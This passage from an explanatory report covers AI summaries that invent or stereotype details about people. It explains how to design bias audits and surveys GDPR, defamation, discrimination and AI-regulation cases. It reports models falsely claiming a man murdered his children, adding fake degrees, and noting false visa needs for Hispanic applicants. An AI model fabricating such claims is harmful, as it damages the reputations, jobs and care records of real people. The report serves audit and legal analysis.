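The figure 7.85 comes from the significance level and the 80% chance, as (1.96 + 0.84)². For a mention of leadership in 50% of men's summaries and 40% of women's, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 summaries for each gender. Rarer details need fewer, and smaller differences need many more:

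| Rate for one group | Rate for the other | Summaries needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 138 |
| 30% | 20% | 291 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 |
| 50% | 45% | 1,562 |

Suppose the company runs 400 of each and finds leadership in 212 of the men's summaries (53%) and 168 of the women's (42%). The difference is 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 18. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in about two of every thousand tests, so the company has good evidence of a problem, but the wide interval leaves its size uncertain.

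These numbers assume that every summary is an independent piece of evidence, which isn't true if the company uses a few names over and over. The usual correction multiplies the sample by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of summaries per name, and r measures how similar summaries with the same name are. With eight names per gender, 50 summaries per name and an r of just 0.02, the company would need almost twice as many summaries as it would if r were zero. It is better to use many names a few times each, and many résumés rather than one. Using the same résumés for both genders also helps, because the company can then compare the two versions of each résumé directly.

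To avoid false alarms, the company should also run some résumés twice under the same name. Nghiem and colleagues did this and found that much of the variation they first saw between names appeared even when the name stayed the same. The company should choose the detail before looking at the results, so that it doesn't pick out a difference that arose by chance.

A doctor with only one summary can't do any of this, but can still run the task again, as Koenecke and colleagues did with Whisper. A diagnosis that appears in only one of the two summaries is worth checking against the notes, although one that appears in both may still be false.

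### Why one check can't replace the other

Suppose Kelly and Joseph both managed a team of six and both organised the office party. Joseph's summary mentions the team, and Kelly's mentions the party. Both statements are true, so a fact checker would approve both summaries. If the pattern recurs across many summaries, the bias is in what the model selected.

A bias score compares groups, so it can't distinguish a model that invents nothing from one that invents equally often about every group. For example, a model that adds a false master's degree to 5% of all résumés, whatever the applicant's name, would have a bias score of zero.

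Detecting stereotyped fabrication in the strict sense requires both checks. An auditor would trace the claims in every summary from a swap test back to the source, sort the unsupported ones by type, and compare how often each type appears under each name. Rickman did a limited version of this for invented diagnoses in care summaries. Combining the checks takes more work than doing either alone, which may be why so few studies have done it.

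### Accuracy of personal data

European privacy law treats a false statement about a person as a problem in itself. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and people can ask for corrections. A council that files a summary containing a diagnosis invented by a model is responsible for that record, no matter which company made the model.

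The best-known complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. According to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, a European privacy group, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and gender of his children. noyb filed the complaint in Norway in March 2025. Ireland's data protection authority now leads the case, which noyb still listed as pending 20 months after filing.

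An earlier noyb complaint, from April 2024, was about a public figure's date of birth, the kind of fact that models are especially likely to get wrong. OpenAI replied that it could block the data in answers to certain prompts but couldn't correct it. The complaint had reached the Irish authority's complaint-handling unit by January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes probably doesn't satisfy the law. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reports that a taskforce of European regulators found such measures helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". According to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, the taskforce also noted that OpenAI steers people towards deletion when correction isn't feasible. Deletion is a reasonable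 remedy for a false claim in a chatbot, but a patient usually needs the record corrected.

Lawyers still disagree about whether every invented statement is personal data. Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. On that view, the accuracy rule would apply to a false line in a case note but might not apply to a short story about a real person. This distinction closely matches the one between requested and unrequested inventions.

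The accuracy rule works much less well against stereotyped tone than against invented facts. Kelly could prove that she never earned a degree in Mexico, but she would struggle to prove that calling her "well-liked" is inaccurate.

### Suing over an invented fact

People have also sued over false statements, with mixed results. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes the case of Mark Walters, an American radio host. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and Walters hadn't shown that it harmed him.

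In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a student's claim over false information about a university campus. Cai explains that the court required proof of both fault and actual harm, and the student had neither. German courts seem stricter. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that two German courts have treated AI answers as the platform's own speech, which makes it harder for a company to claim that it only carries other people's statements.

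Holmen and Walters learned what ChatGPT had written about them, but a rejected applicant seldom sees the summary that a recruiter read. The applicant therefore has little chance of finding a false sentence in it, let alone proving that it changed the outcome.

### Discrimination law and Mobley v. Workday

American employment law covers treatment and outcomes, not the accuracy of documents. Applicants can sue an employer for treating them worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. They can also sue over disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately excludes one group without a good business reason. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but it couldn't repeal the statute, and individuals can still sue.

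The leading case about AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

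In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The judge also called it "odd" for Workday, a California company, to argue that California's civil rights laws don't apply to it, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

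The case against Workday could make software vendors liable as well as employers, but it concerns which applicants passed the screening. Even if Workday lost, an applicant harmed by an invented immigration status would still have to show either that the employer treated them differently because of their origin or that the tool disadvantaged their group as a whole.

### What selection rates miss

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year and must publish a summary of the results. The central measure is:

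impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, but by a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

This is a sensible test of a tool that selects people, but it can easily miss a biased document. Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Hispanic applicants apply, and a tool passes 300 from each group to a hiring manager with a short summary of each person. The impact ratio is 1.00, which is perfect. The tool has also added "may need visa sponsorship" to 30 of the Hispanic summaries, falsely in every case. The manager interviews half of the applicants in general but none of those 30:

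| Stage | White applicants | Hispanic applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the tool | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Interviewed by the manager | 150 | 135 | 0.90 |

The audit covers only the first row and finds nothing. The second row's ratio is 0.90, well above the rule-of-thumb threshold, so measuring it would not reveal a problem either. About 15 people would still have lost an interview because of a sentence a model made up.

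The audit may not apply to a tool that only writes summaries. The law covers tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, which substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. A prose summary probably doesn't count as simplified output, however much it influences the reader.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's new law comes closer to dealing with invented details. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed its earlier AI Act before it took effect and replaced it on 14 May 2026. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027.

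It covers software that processes personal data to "make, guide or assist" an important decision about someone, in areas such as jobs, housing, health care and public benefits. The output must have a real effect on the decision, so clerical uses don't count (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A summary that a recruiter relies on could well qualify, even without a score.

After an unfavourable decision, the organisation must explain what part the software played. The person can then ask how to correct personal data that is factually wrong, but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could therefore correct an invented foreign degree, but probably not a remark that they seem more supportive than decisive. Errors would remain if the applicant got the job or never asked.

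How strictly Colorado will enforce the law at first is uncertain. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, the attorney general published draft rules in October and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". A fabrication that nobody noticed would probably not count as intentional. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because of a lawsuit that the AI company xAI brought against the earlier law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the deadline.

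California's rules for automated decisions take effect on the same day and give people access to the output about them, which would help an applicant discover a false detail. However, the rules apply only when a business makes the decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if they understand the output, consider it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. A recruiter who reads an AI summary and then decides could easily meet these conditions, so the stereotyped summary would fall outside the rules.

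### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, public benefits and policing. Providers will have to examine their data for bias, keep logs, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and design for human oversight. The Act specifically mentions that overseers should be aware of automation bias.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

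| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by October. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly provided more time and left the Act's underlying problems unsolved.

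The Act could reach documents that selection-rate audits miss, because its duties cover how a system works as well as whom it selects. Much will depend on whether a tool is classified as high-risk, since the Act exempts some tools that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. A program that evaluates applicants while summarising their résumés would probably count as high-risk, but the maker of a tool that only transcribes a social worker's visit could argue that it merely helps prepare for a human decision. A tool of roughly that kind produced the invented suicidal thoughts in a social work file.
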